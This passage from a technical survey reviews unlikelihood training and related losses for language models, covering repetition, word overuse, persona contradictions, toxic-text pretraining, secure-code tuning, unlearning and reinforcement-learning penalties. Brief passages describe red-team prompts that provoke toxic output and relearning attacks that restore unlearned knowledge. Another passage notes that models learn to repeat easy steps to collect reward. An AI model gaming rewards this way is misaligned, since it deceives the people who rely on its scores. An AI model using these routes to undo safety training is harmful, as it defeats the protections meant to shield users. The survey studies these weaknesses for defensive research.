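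$$\beta(c) = 1 + \cos\bigl((1-p_c)\,\pi\bigr)$$

A token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 1.95, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets 0.05. A separate loss on whole replies also trains the model to represent a conversation differently from replies that copy heavily.

The researchers counted a reply as degenerate if more than 70% of it matched the passage, word for word and in the same order, with gaps allowed. By this measure, 52.3% of replies were degenerate after likelihood training, 25.2% after ordinary unlikelihood training and 7.9% with the new method. When the new method was used without the loss on whole replies, 22.5% were degenerate, so the improved candidates and weights reduced degeneration only slightly by themselves.

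The program also used the length of the match to choose negative examples, which gives the method an advantage on this test. But human judges confirmed some of the improvement. They found the new method's replies more coherent than those from ordinary unlikelihood training in 22.8% of comparisons and less coherent in 6.8%.

#### Overused words

Li and colleagues also found that their model used common words too often. For each word, they compared its share of the model's recent output, $p_{\text{model}}$, with its share of human text, $p_{\text{human}}$, and set the weight to

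$$\beta(c) = p_{\text{model}}(c)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{model}}(c)}{p_{\text{human}}(c)}$$

A word that makes up 2% of the model's output and 1% of human text gets a weight of 0.014. A word that makes up 0.02% of the model's output and 0.01% of human text gets a hundredth of that weight, although the model also overuses it by a factor of two. Words that the model doesn't overuse get no penalty. Because the weights are small, the researchers multiplied the penalty by a factor $\alpha$ of up to 1,000.

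The tests used ConvAI2, a dataset of casual conversations in which each speaker has a short personal description, or persona. Words were sorted into four groups, which account for 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of human usage. F1 measures how many words a model's reply shares with the human reply.

| | Frequent | Medium | Rare | Rarest | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | – | – |
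| Likelihood only | 49.1% | 28.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 11.4 | .199 |
| α = 1 | 48.3% | 28.9% | 16.3% | 6.3% | 11.4 | .200 |
| α = 10 | 45.9% | 32.8% | 15.4% | 5.8% | 11.9 | .201 |
| α = 100 | 43.0% | 33.5% | 16.3% | 7.1% | 12.5 | .190 |
| α = 1,000 | 39.9% | 33.9% | 18.8% | 7.3% | 14.4 | .174 |

With the strongest penalty, the model used frequent words as often as people do, but its perplexity rose by 26%. More than half of the removed probability went to medium-frequency words, which the model then overused, and the rarest words gained very little. This is consistent with the gradient of the unlikelihood loss, which raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to the probability they already have.

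People who read whole conversations significantly preferred the models with $\alpha$ set to 10 and 100 to the original model, but not those with $\alpha$ set to 1 or 1,000. Matching human word statistics exactly was therefore not the best target.

Nucleus sampling can produce similar word frequencies without retraining. With a threshold of 0.5, frequent words made up 42.5% of the output, close to the result for $\alpha = 100$, but F1 was .160, compared with .190 for $\alpha = 100$. This comparison probably favours the penalty, because a sampled reply can be good and still share few words with the human one.

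### Contradictions

For contradictions, Li and colleagues used Dialogue NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs from conversations between people with assigned personas. Crowdworkers labelled the fact each sentence states, and the dataset's creators derived the relation between the sentences from these facts. For example, "I love running" contradicts "I do not like running though", while "I despise running" follows from it (is entailed). A sentence is neutral if it neither contradicts the other nor follows from it.

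The researchers applied the unlikelihood loss to about 110,000 contradictory replies and the likelihood loss to about 310,000 acceptable ones. They then tested the model on new pairs, each with one acceptable and one contradictory reply to the same sentence, and counted the reply with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

| Type of reply | Perplexity, before | Perplexity, after | Chosen over a contradiction, before | Chosen over a contradiction, after |
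|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, from the same conversation | 8.54 | 9.1 | 72% | 96% |
| Entailed, matched by fact labels only | 17.5 | 26.6 | 41% | 85% |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 | 18% | 78% |
| Contradictory | 12.5 | 248.9 | – | – |

The original model chose the neutral reply only 18% of the time, while random guessing would have chosen it half the time, so the model strongly preferred contradictions. Li and colleagues suggest this is because a contradiction often reuses the words of the sentence it contradicts, which makes it easy to predict. In one example, a speaker mentions having worked in real estate for 12 years. A near-copy that said fifteen years had a perplexity of only 3.1 under the original model and 17.6 after unlikelihood training.

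The rise in perplexity from 12.5 to 248.9 means that the average token of a contradictory reply became about 20 times less probable. On ordinary ConvAI2 conversations, perplexity rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. The largest side effect was on entailed replies matched by their fact labels, whose tokens became about a third less probable on average. These replies state the same facts as the original sentence, so they probably share many words with the contradictions, and the penalty covered every token of a contradiction.

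At least in selected examples, the penalty can depend on what came before a sentence, rather than applying to the sentence everywhere. After training, "I love running" had a perplexity of 226.9 when the speaker disliked running and 3.1 when the speaker liked it. "I despise running" had a perplexity of 247.1 when the speaker liked running.

#### Whole conversations

The effect was weaker when the replies followed a full conversation and a persona description.

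| Type of reply | Perplexity, before | Perplexity, after | Chosen over a contradiction, before | Chosen over a contradiction, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, matched by fact labels | 23.3 | 21.5 | 66.5% | 89.0% |
| Neutral | 45.1 | 40.3 | 36.8% | 69.8% |
| Contradictory | 35.9 | 63.5 | – | – |

Here the average token of a contradiction became less than twice as improbable. Perplexity on ConvAI2 rose to 11.8.

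Some of the improvement in this test may come from the likelihood loss on acceptable replies, which the original model hadn't trained on and which became more probable. For single sentences, the acceptable replies became less probable, so the improvement must have come from the penalty.

In both tests, the model ranked replies that the researchers supplied. The tests didn't count contradictions in replies the model generated, and the negative examples came from labelled data instead of the model's own mistakes. A model may rank a neutral reply above one particular contradiction and still generate a different contradiction. Li and colleagues released 13 trained models, nine for copying and repetition and four for word choice, but none for contradiction, so other researchers couldn't easily check whether this happened.

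### Counting contradictions in generated replies

A later study, which shares one author with Li and colleagues' work, did test generated replies. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, start from a weakness of the unlikelihood loss, which lowers a bad token's probability without controlling which tokens replace it. For each token of a bad reply, their program samples an alternative from the model's most probable other tokens and compares the two logits:

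$$L = \log\bigl(1 + \exp(a_{\text{bad}} - a_{\text{alt}})\bigr)$$

The push on the bad token's logit is

$$-\frac{p_{\text{bad}}}{p_{\text{bad}} + p_{\text{alt}}}$$

and the alternative gets an equal push upwards. The loss doesn't push any other logit. If the bad token has a probability of 0.6 and the alternative 0.3, the pushes are −0.67 and +0.67. If the bad token has only 0.01 and the alternative 0.5, they are about −0.02 and +0.02, so the penalty on rare tokens fades here too.

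However, the alternative can be just as bad. In the earlier bracket example, after `[(` the model gives `]` a probability of 0.5, `[` 0.4 and `)`, the only legal token, 0.1. If the program penalises `]`, it will choose `[` as the alternative 80% of the time and make another forbidden token more likely. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the model is already good enough to suggest reasonable replacements.

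They also train in rounds. After the first round, the model generates new replies, a classifier labels them as good or bad, and training continues on the enlarged dataset. The negative examples then include the model's own mistakes, which were missing from Li and colleagues' contradiction training.

The contradiction test used BlenderBot, a dialogue model with 400 million parameters, fine-tuned on DECODE, a dataset of replies that people had labelled as contradictory or not. A classifier then judged each model's replies. Reranking leaves the model unchanged and uses a classifier to choose one of several generated replies.

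| Method | Replies judged consistent | F1 on ConvAI2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.3% | 18.0 |
| Reranking | 87.0% | 17.1 |
| Unlikelihood loss | 92.3% | 18.0 |
| CRINGE loss, one round | 95.3% | 18.4 |
| CRINGE loss, repeated rounds | 96.5% | 18.4 |

This is better evidence for unlikelihood training than the ranking test, because it shows that contradictions in generated replies fell by 63%. The CRINGE loss removed more contradictions, even in a single round. The result for repeated rounds is less certain, because the classifier that graded the replies may also have labelled them during training, as happened in the same paper's safety experiment. If so, the model may have learned to avoid only the contradictions that this classifier recognises.

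On a broader task, the two losses performed almost equally well. The researchers trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters on about 22,000 conversations in which people had marked each of a model's replies as good or bad. The F1 score was 17.5 with the unlikelihood loss and 17.8 with the CRINGE loss, compared with 14.9 for the original model.

#### From bad replies to preferences

By 2023, datasets of paired replies with the better one marked had become more common than datasets of replies labeled good or bad. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, adapted the CRINGE loss to these preference pairs. They multiplied the loss by a gate that closes once the preferred reply is much more probable than the rejected one, so that training concentrates on pairs where the model doesn't yet strongly favor the preferred reply.

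On AlpacaFarm, a test of following general instructions, a language-model judge compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The new method won 54.7% of the time, compared with 47.7% for the original CRINGE loss, 48.5% for reinforcement learning and 50.2% for DPO. However, the new method had two rounds of training, while DPO had one. DPO reached 53.6% with two rounds, so most of the new method's lead came from the extra round.

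#### Keeping to a persona

Recent work on consistency usually tests long conversations and uses a language model as the judge. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied models that play a patient, a student or a chat partner. Simulated patients with depression, for example, often seemed cured after a few turns. A judge model checked every line against the persona, and reinforcement learning rewarded lines that fitted it. This training raised the consistency score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 37.6% for patients, 20.6% for students and 58.5% for chat partners. It also did better than supervised fine-tuning, which is likelihood training on example conversations.

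The judge agreed with people about 80% of the time, while people agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so what counts as a contradiction is partly a matter of opinion. The researchers also acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified changes, such as when a patient begins to feel better. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes a similar risk that training for consistency may smooth out real contradictions in the opinions of people whose views don't fit a familiar pattern.

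*OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) gives a model a character summary of about 100 tokens and has it generate a conversation. A slowly updated copy of the model receives the full character profile, about 2,000 tokens long, and computes its own probabilities at each position. Training then moves the first model's probabilities towards the copy's. The method has no explicit penalty for contradictions, but if the full profile makes a word unlikely, that word loses probability, and the copy's probabilities also determine which words should gain. The program therefore doesn't have to decide which tokens of a bad reply to penalise or sample an alternative for each.

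The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured how well its replies fitted the character, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | After 10 turns | After 60 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 60.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 86.0 | 74.0 |
| OSPD | 88.2 | 83.0 |

The difference grows with the length of the conversation, probably because OSPD trains on conversations of up to 40 turns that the model generated, including its small departures from the character. The comparison also included DPO and a contrastive method, but not the unlikelihood or CRINGE losses, so it doesn't show how a direct penalty on contradictions would perform over 60 turns.

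## Toxic text and insecure code

He and Glass wrote their hostile sentences by hand, but web text contains many insults, along with private details and flawed programs. A language model trained to imitate this text will sometimes reproduce them. A developer can remove the bad text before training, or keep it and apply an unlikelihood loss to it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, argue for keeping it, because removing it reduces the amount of training data, which weakens the model's abilities, and makes the data less varied, which can make the model less robust and more biased.

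### Six training objectives compared

The researchers trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch, each on 3.3 billion tokens of text or code. They set three constraints: no toxic text, no personal data, and compliance with PEP 8, the Python style guide.

A program split prose into sentences and code into lines, then scored each segment. The toxicity score was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the sentence was toxic. The personal data score was the number of names, email addresses and similar items per character, and the code score was the number of style violations per character.

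The unlikelihood loss penalized a segment if its score exceeded a threshold. For personal data and code style, the threshold was zero, so one item of personal data or one style violation was enough. For toxicity, it was 0.00078, so the loss could penalize a sentence even if the classifier gave it a 99.9% probability of being harmless.

| Objective | What training does |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Trains on all the text in the usual way |
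| Filtering | Drops the documents with the worst average scores and repeats the rest to make up the lost tokens |
| Conditional training | Puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment and trains on everything; generation then starts from the "good" marker |
| Unlikelihood | Applies the likelihood loss to good segments and the unlikelihood loss to every token of bad ones |
| Reward-weighted regression | Multiplies each segment's likelihood loss by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is minus the segment's score and $\beta$ is a constant |
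| Advantage-weighted regression | Does the same, but first subtracts the model's own estimate of $R$ at each token |

The unlikelihood loss greatly reduced toxicity but had little effect on personal data or code style. Conditional training did well on all three and cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

The researchers then had InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, write prompts intended to provoke bad outputs. It did this over ten rounds, using the most successful prompts so far as examples. The worst prompt it found for the likelihood model led to replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for conditional training and 0.008 for unlikelihood training. With personal data, however, the unlikelihood model was the least robust.

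Korbak and colleagues don't give a reason for this difference, but the gradient may explain it. Insults reuse a small set of words, so the penalty keeps lowering the probability of the same tokens. Phone numbers vary in their digits. If the model gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, penalising one digit raises the probability of the other nine, and over many phone numbers these changes cancel out. For code style, the likely reason is that the researchers settled on a penalty weight of 0.01, compared with 1 for the other two constraints.

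Unlikelihood training also made the toxicity model worse at other tasks. The table shows average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after further training on each task.

| Objective | Toxicity models | Personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
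| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

On prose, the penalty harmed the model only in the cases where it worked. The toxicity model was also very poor at predicting the last word of a passage. Some of its resistance to hostile prompts may therefore come from general damage, since a model that writes worse text may also write fewer fluent insults. The low threshold probably added to the damage by penalising many harmless sentences. On code, the unlikelihood model improved little in style and still solved the fewest programming problems of the six models.

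Conditional training was the best compromise overall, and it worked better the earlier it began. The average score for personal data was 0.0013 when all of training used the markers, 0.0018 when only the second half did, and 0.0023 when only the last tenth did.

### Secure and insecure versions of a program

The penalty in these experiments covered the whole of a toxic sentence, even if only one or two of its words were offensive. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) penalises only the tokens that make a program vulnerable. Its method, SafeCoder, uses pairs of programs that do the same job, one secure and one not. In one pair, both programs generate an RSA encryption key, but the insecure one contains `bits=1024` and the secure one `bits=2048`. A 1,024-bit key is too short to be safe.

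The pairs come from security fixes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and record each change. The researchers narrowed 145 million changes to about 150,000 by searching for keywords and limiting the size of the change. They then ran CodeQL, a program that looks for known types of vulnerability, on the code before and after each change. It could analyse about 25,000 of these cases and confirmed 1,211 as fixes because it found a vulnerability before the change and none after. Removing excess examples of common flaws and a few labelling errors left 465 pairs. The researchers added older, manually checked examples to bring the total to 1,268, and GPT-4 wrote the instruction for each new pair.

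To find the tokens responsible, a program compares the two versions and marks the differences, which make up about 9% of the tokens in the new pairs. Let $m_t$ be 1 for a marked token and 0 for any other, let $s$ be the secure program, and let $v$ be the vulnerable one. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_t m_t^{s}\log p(s_t \mid s_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_t m_t^{v}\log\bigl(1-p(v_t \mid v_{<t})\bigr)$$

where each probability also depends on the instruction. The two programs are identical up to `bits=`, so the likelihood loss raises `2048` at the same position where the penalty lowers `1024`. This means that the removed probability doesn't simply go to another bad token, at least at the first difference. After that, the two programs have different prefixes.

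The researchers mixed these pairs with a much larger set of ordinary instructions and answers to preserve the model's other abilities. They tested six models on 60 coding tasks, generating 100 programs for each task and checking them with CodeQL. HumanEval measures how often a model's first attempt at a programming problem works.

| Model | Secure programs, ordinary tuning | Secure programs, SafeCoder | HumanEval, ordinary tuning | HumanEval, SafeCoder |
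|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9% | 92.1% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 68.3% | 93.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6% | 91.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 69.9% | 90.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 89.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% |

HumanEval scores fell for all six models, by 1.6 points on average. On a second programming benchmark, four models stayed level, one lost 2.7 points and one gained 5.6, so coding ability fell only slightly overall.

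#### How much the penalty adds

The likelihood loss on secure code accounts for some of this improvement. The researchers retrained two of the models, leaving out one part of the method each time.

| Training | StarCoder-1B | Phi-2-2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 62.9% | 69.9% |
| SafeCoder without the unlikelihood loss | 87.0% | 79.0% |
| SafeCoder on all tokens, not just the changed ones | 79.9% | 80.3% |
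| Full SafeCoder | 92.1% | 90.9% |

For StarCoder-1B, training on secure examples alone produced 24 of the 29 points gained. For Phi-2, it produced 9 of the 21 points, and the penalty produced more than half. Restricting both losses to the changed tokens mattered at least as much as the penalty did in StarCoder-1B, and nearly as much in Phi-2.

The improvement didn't extend reliably to types of vulnerability missing from the training data. On those, the share of secure programs rose from 57.7% to 67.4% for Mistral-7B, hardly changed for CodeLlama-7B and Phi-2, and fell from 61.4% to 57.4% for StarCoder-1B.

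Results on some tasks also got much worse. StarCoder-1B's share of secure programs fell from 97% to 3% on a password-hashing task in Python and from 81% to 5% on a database query in Go. A version trained without the 465 new pairs scored 93% and 100% on these tasks, so the new pairs probably caused the failures. CodeQL both selected those pairs and graded the results. If CodeQL misses a type of flaw, the training data will rarely cover that flaw and the test won't reveal it.

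#### Secure-code training since SafeCoder

Later methods still focus on the tokens that matter for security but replace the unlikelihood loss. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) first trains a model to describe the possible vulnerability and then write secure code. It then uses a form of preference training that focuses on the code where the secure and insecure versions differ. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) uses reinforcement learning and includes SafeCoder among its baselines.

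Newer models still write insecure code. *SecureForge* (2026) reports that more than 13% of frontier models' outputs remained vulnerable even when the prompt asked for secure code and included the checking tool's guidelines. An automated search for better system prompts cut vulnerabilities by up to 48% without retraining the models or making their code work less often.

### Does a model need to see bad text?

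Several recent experiments support keeping bad text in training data, though not necessarily penalising it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models and measured how often they complied with harmful requests after further training on harmless maths problems. Using only the safest category of web text raised the rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding harmful text rewritten with explanations of its dangers lowered it to 33.6%. Also adding examples of refusals and lessons about why such content is harmful lowered it to 20.0%.

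Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content, to otherwise clean data. They used ordinary likelihood training with no penalty, then tried to make the models less toxic by several methods, including DPO and steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from toxicity as it generates text. The table shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

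| Later treatment | Clean data only | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |

The toxic data made the untreated model worse but easier to correct. The researchers attribute this to the model representing toxicity more distinctly when it has more examples, which lets later training or steering target toxicity with less effect on everything else. Above 10% toxic data, the steered model's toxicity began to rise again.

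#### Leaving the loss out instead of reversing it

The likelihood loss can also skip bad tokens while leaving them in the text the model reads. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) compared this masking with the unlikelihood loss in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They continued training OLMo 1B, a model whose original training data contained very little toxic text, on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter.

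Both methods kept toxic output low and made the model's internal activations more useful for recognising toxic comments than ordinary training on the same text did. The model still learns about the toxic text because it has to predict the harmless words that follow.

The penalty made the model worse at predicting harmless text, which masking avoided. On harmless Reddit posts, perplexity was 17.91 with the unlikelihood loss and 17.14 with masking. The researchers had already limited the penalty to sentences with a toxicity score above 0.99, because a wider penalty slightly harmed the model. Masking could safely include sentences that were less clearly toxic.

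In a second experiment, they trained the model on facts about invented authors while treating the authors' names as bad tokens.

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masked loss | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood loss | 1.5% | 22.3% |

Most of the reduction came from no longer rewarding the names, and the penalty added a little more. The model also learned many of the facts in both cases. Learning them is useful for a model that has to recognise abuse, but not if the facts themselves are dangerous.

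Removing the text from the training data may work better for dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering out text related to biological threats gave lasting protection, and contrasted this with the weaker results of filtering for toxicity. This is probably because a model can't easily work out specialised scientific facts it has never read, but can form insults from ordinary words.

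#### When the classifier is wrong

All these methods inherit the classifier's mistakes, but the consequences differ.

| Method | Bad text that the classifier misses | Harmless text that it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The model learns to write it | The model never sees it |
| Masked loss | The model learns to write it | The model reads it but doesn't learn to write it |
| Conditional training | The model learns to write it after the "good" marker | The model learns to write it after the "bad" marker |
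| Unlikelihood | The model learns to write it | The model learns to avoid it |

The last column matters most when bad text is rare, because false alarms can then outnumber real violations. False alarms can also be more common for text about some groups than others. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) cites earlier work in which filtering a large web dataset was associated with fewer mentions of groups vulnerable to discrimination. An unlikelihood penalty based on the same kind of filter could train a model to avoid mentioning those groups at all.

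#### Labelling bad text

Labelling errors do less harm in conditional training because the model still learns from the mislabelled text. Maini and colleagues used a related method, inserting a warning tag at random points in harmful passages. During generation, a modified beam search estimates how likely each partial output is to produce the tag next and discards the half most likely to do so. The model complied with about 8% of harmful requests when the tags were used throughout pretraining, and about 30% when they appeared only in fine-tuning. *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025) instead fine-tunes an existing model to produce a special token when its own output becomes harmful.

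Wang and colleagues object that a model trained with labels still learns to write the bad text. Anyone with a copy of the model can supply the "bad" marker or turn off the modified search. Korbak and colleagues also found that hostile prompts can defeat the "good" marker. The worst prompt was 20 times as effective against conditional training as against unlikelihood training. Labels therefore seem better suited to a model that the developer runs than to one that others can download and modify.

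### Unlearning with negative gradients

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge or behaviour a model has already learned. The most direct method, gradient ascent, minimises $\log p$ on the unwanted text, so the gradient doesn't fade as the text becomes improbable. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes two common modifications. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on text the model should retain. Negative preference optimization adapts DPO by using the unwanted text as rejected responses, with no preferred responses.

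The effect is often shallow. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) cites several studies in which a little fine-tuning, sometimes on largely unrelated data, restored the removed behaviour. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) takes this as a sign that gradient methods may mainly block access to knowledge instead of erasing it. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) tries to make negative preference optimization harder to reverse by training against small changes to the model's parameters.

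Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, applied gradient ascent during pretraining instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They ranked documents by medical content with a classifier and removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they took one ascent step on the most medical of the removed documents. They then measured how many tokens of medical text an attacker would need to fine-tune on to match the loss that a model trained on unfiltered text gets on medical papers.

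| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

For the larger model, recovery took about 20 times as much training with gradient ascent as with filtering alone. Loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than for an unfiltered model, but performance on biology questions fell more. The token-filtering method comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which removes short medical passages and keeps the rest of the document.

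The researchers also compared gradient ascent with six other losses on the smallest model. One of these stopped lowering a token's probability once it fell below that of a uniform guess, similar to how the unlikelihood loss fades. Plain ascent gave the best balance between resistance and general ability. The researchers didn't test the unlikelihood loss, but this result suggests that fading isn't always an advantage. Fading protects the model when the aim is to avoid certain outputs. Here the aim was to damage a whole area of knowledge, and the 50 ordinary steps between ascent steps could repair much of the harm outside that area.

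That repair depended on how the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters, kept its running averages of past gradients. When ordinary training and gradient ascent shared these averages, the smallest model's loss on biology text rose by 25.6, compared with 0.57 when each had its own. The shared version also appeared to suppress medical knowledge much better, but almost all of that extra effect disappeared within the first few steps of an attack.

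Even in the strongest result, an attacker needs only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining, to recover the medical knowledge.

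## Reinforcement learning that penalises wrong outputs

Gradient ascent and the unlikelihood loss need text or tokens that a check has already marked as bad, while reinforcement learning needs only a score for each finished output. It therefore suits constraints such as toxicity or bias, where a classifier can rate a whole text but may not be able to identify the words at fault. Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, gave this reason for adding a reward to unlikelihood training. They tested the method on repetition, where a program can also find the faulty tokens, so their experiment compares the two kinds of penalty directly.

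### A reward for not repeating

The model continues a 50-token prefix with up to 100 tokens chosen by greedy search. Its reward is one minus the share of repeated 4-grams, so a continuation with 40% repeats earns 0.6. The program then subtracts a baseline, which is the average reward in the batch. The result is the continuation's advantage. With $m$ continuations of $T$ tokens each, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(R_j-\bar R)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\log p\bigl(x^{(j)}_t\mid x^{(j)}_{<t}\bigr)$$

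Suppose three continuations contain 10%, 40% and 70% repeated tokens, and the reward is the fraction of tokens that aren't repeats. The rewards are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and subtracting their mean gives advantages of +0.3, 0 and −0.3. The update makes every token in the first continuation more probable, including the repeats, and every token in the third less probable, including those that aren't repeats. The second has no effect on the update. The unlikelihood loss would penalise the repeated tokens in all three.

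In the full method, half of the updates were ordinary likelihood updates, a quarter used the reward and the other quarter used the sequence-level unlikelihood loss, in random order. The researchers fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text for 5,000 updates and repeated each experiment five times. The table shows the share of repeated 4-grams when the reward loss had a weight of 3.

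| Added to likelihood training | Greedy search | Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.9 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | .550 | .013 | 18.61 |
| Unlikelihood | .056 | .006 | 19.44 |
| Reward | .032 | .007 | 19.41 |
| Both, summed in one update | .010 | .007 | 19.34 |
| Both, in separate updates | .009 | .007 | 19.18 |

The results for the reward alone and the unlikelihood loss alone varied so much between runs that the difference between them may be due to chance. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. When only a quarter of the updates targeted repetition, the reward alone got no lower than .022 at any of four reward weights, while the combination reached .007. This is probably because the unlikelihood updates show where the repeats are and the reward doesn't. With nucleus sampling, all the methods performed about equally well.

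The log-derivative trick assumes that the program samples its outputs at random. Greedy outputs aren't random, so updates based on them don't estimate the gradient of the average reward. Lagutin and colleagues nevertheless report that training on greedy outputs reduced repetition more than training on sampled continuations. Giving each token its own reward did worse than scoring the whole text.

### Baselines, ratios and clipping

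Similar updates train models to solve maths and coding problems whose answers a program can check. Two common algorithms are PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization). PPO trains a second network to predict rewards and uses the predictions as its baseline. GRPO generates a group of answers to the same question and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

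$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

A program usually makes several updates from one batch of answers, so the model soon differs from the version that wrote them. Both algorithms correct for this with an importance ratio $\rho$, which is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. For each token, they maximise

$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

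where the clip function limits the ratio to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the advantage is negative, the push on a token stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 can therefore fall to about 0.4 before the push on it stops for that batch. The unlikelihood loss has no such limit and weakens only as the probability itself falls.

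Many programs also add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy, usually the starting model. The likelihood term in unlikelihood training similarly stabilises the model, but it keeps the model close to good examples instead of to its earlier behaviour.

Rewards can also be graded. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) works through a problem whose answer is 117. The exact answer earns 1, 118 earns 0.6 as a known near miss, and other answers earn partial credit for their steps. An answer that repeats itself without reaching 117 loses 0.3, because models often learn to repeat easy steps for credit. A weighted unlikelihood loss can treat one failure as worse than another, but it can't favour the better of two outputs that both pass the check.

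### One group of eight answers

Suppose the answer to a problem is 7, and in eight attempts the model answers 7 twice, 6 four times and 8 twice. The check would also accept "seven", but the model didn't produce it. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or 0.433. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one.

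Each answer counts as one token here, to keep the arithmetic simple. The table shows the average push on each logit over the eight answers, before any clipping.

| Answer | Probability | Group-relative | Reward of −1 for wrong answers only | Unlikelihood on wrong answers | The same, plus likelihood on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (right) | 0.2 | +0.43 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.31 |
| seven (right, not generated) | 0.1 | 0 | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
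| 6 (wrong) | 0.5 | −0.29 | −0.13 | −0.22 | −0.34 |
| 8 (wrong) | 0.2 | −0.14 | −0.10 | +0.05 | 0 |

The group-relative update doesn't change the logit of "seven", because the advantages sum to zero. The unlikelihood loss acts mainly on the most probable wrong answer and, when used alone, raises the logit of the other wrong answer.

Real solutions have hundreds of tokens, and GRPO gives every token of a wrong solution the same advantage of −0.58. The push on a token's logit is that advantage times $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. For a routine algebra token with a probability of 0.98, the push is −0.012. For a mistaken token with a probability of 0.3, it is −0.40, about 35 times as strong. The unlikelihood loss gives −0.98 and −0.30, so it pushes harder on the routine algebra than on the mistake. A reward penalty is therefore safer when the program checks only the final answer.

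The size of the penalty also depends on the rest of the group. If seven of the eight answers are right, the single wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65. If only one is right, each wrong answer gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that in groups with both right and wrong answers, the average GRPO update points in the same direction as the gradient of the expected reward. Such groups are rare for hard problems. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of groups contain no right answer. A fixed penalty on wrong answers still trains the model on those groups, as does the unlikelihood loss.

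### Learning from wrong answers alone

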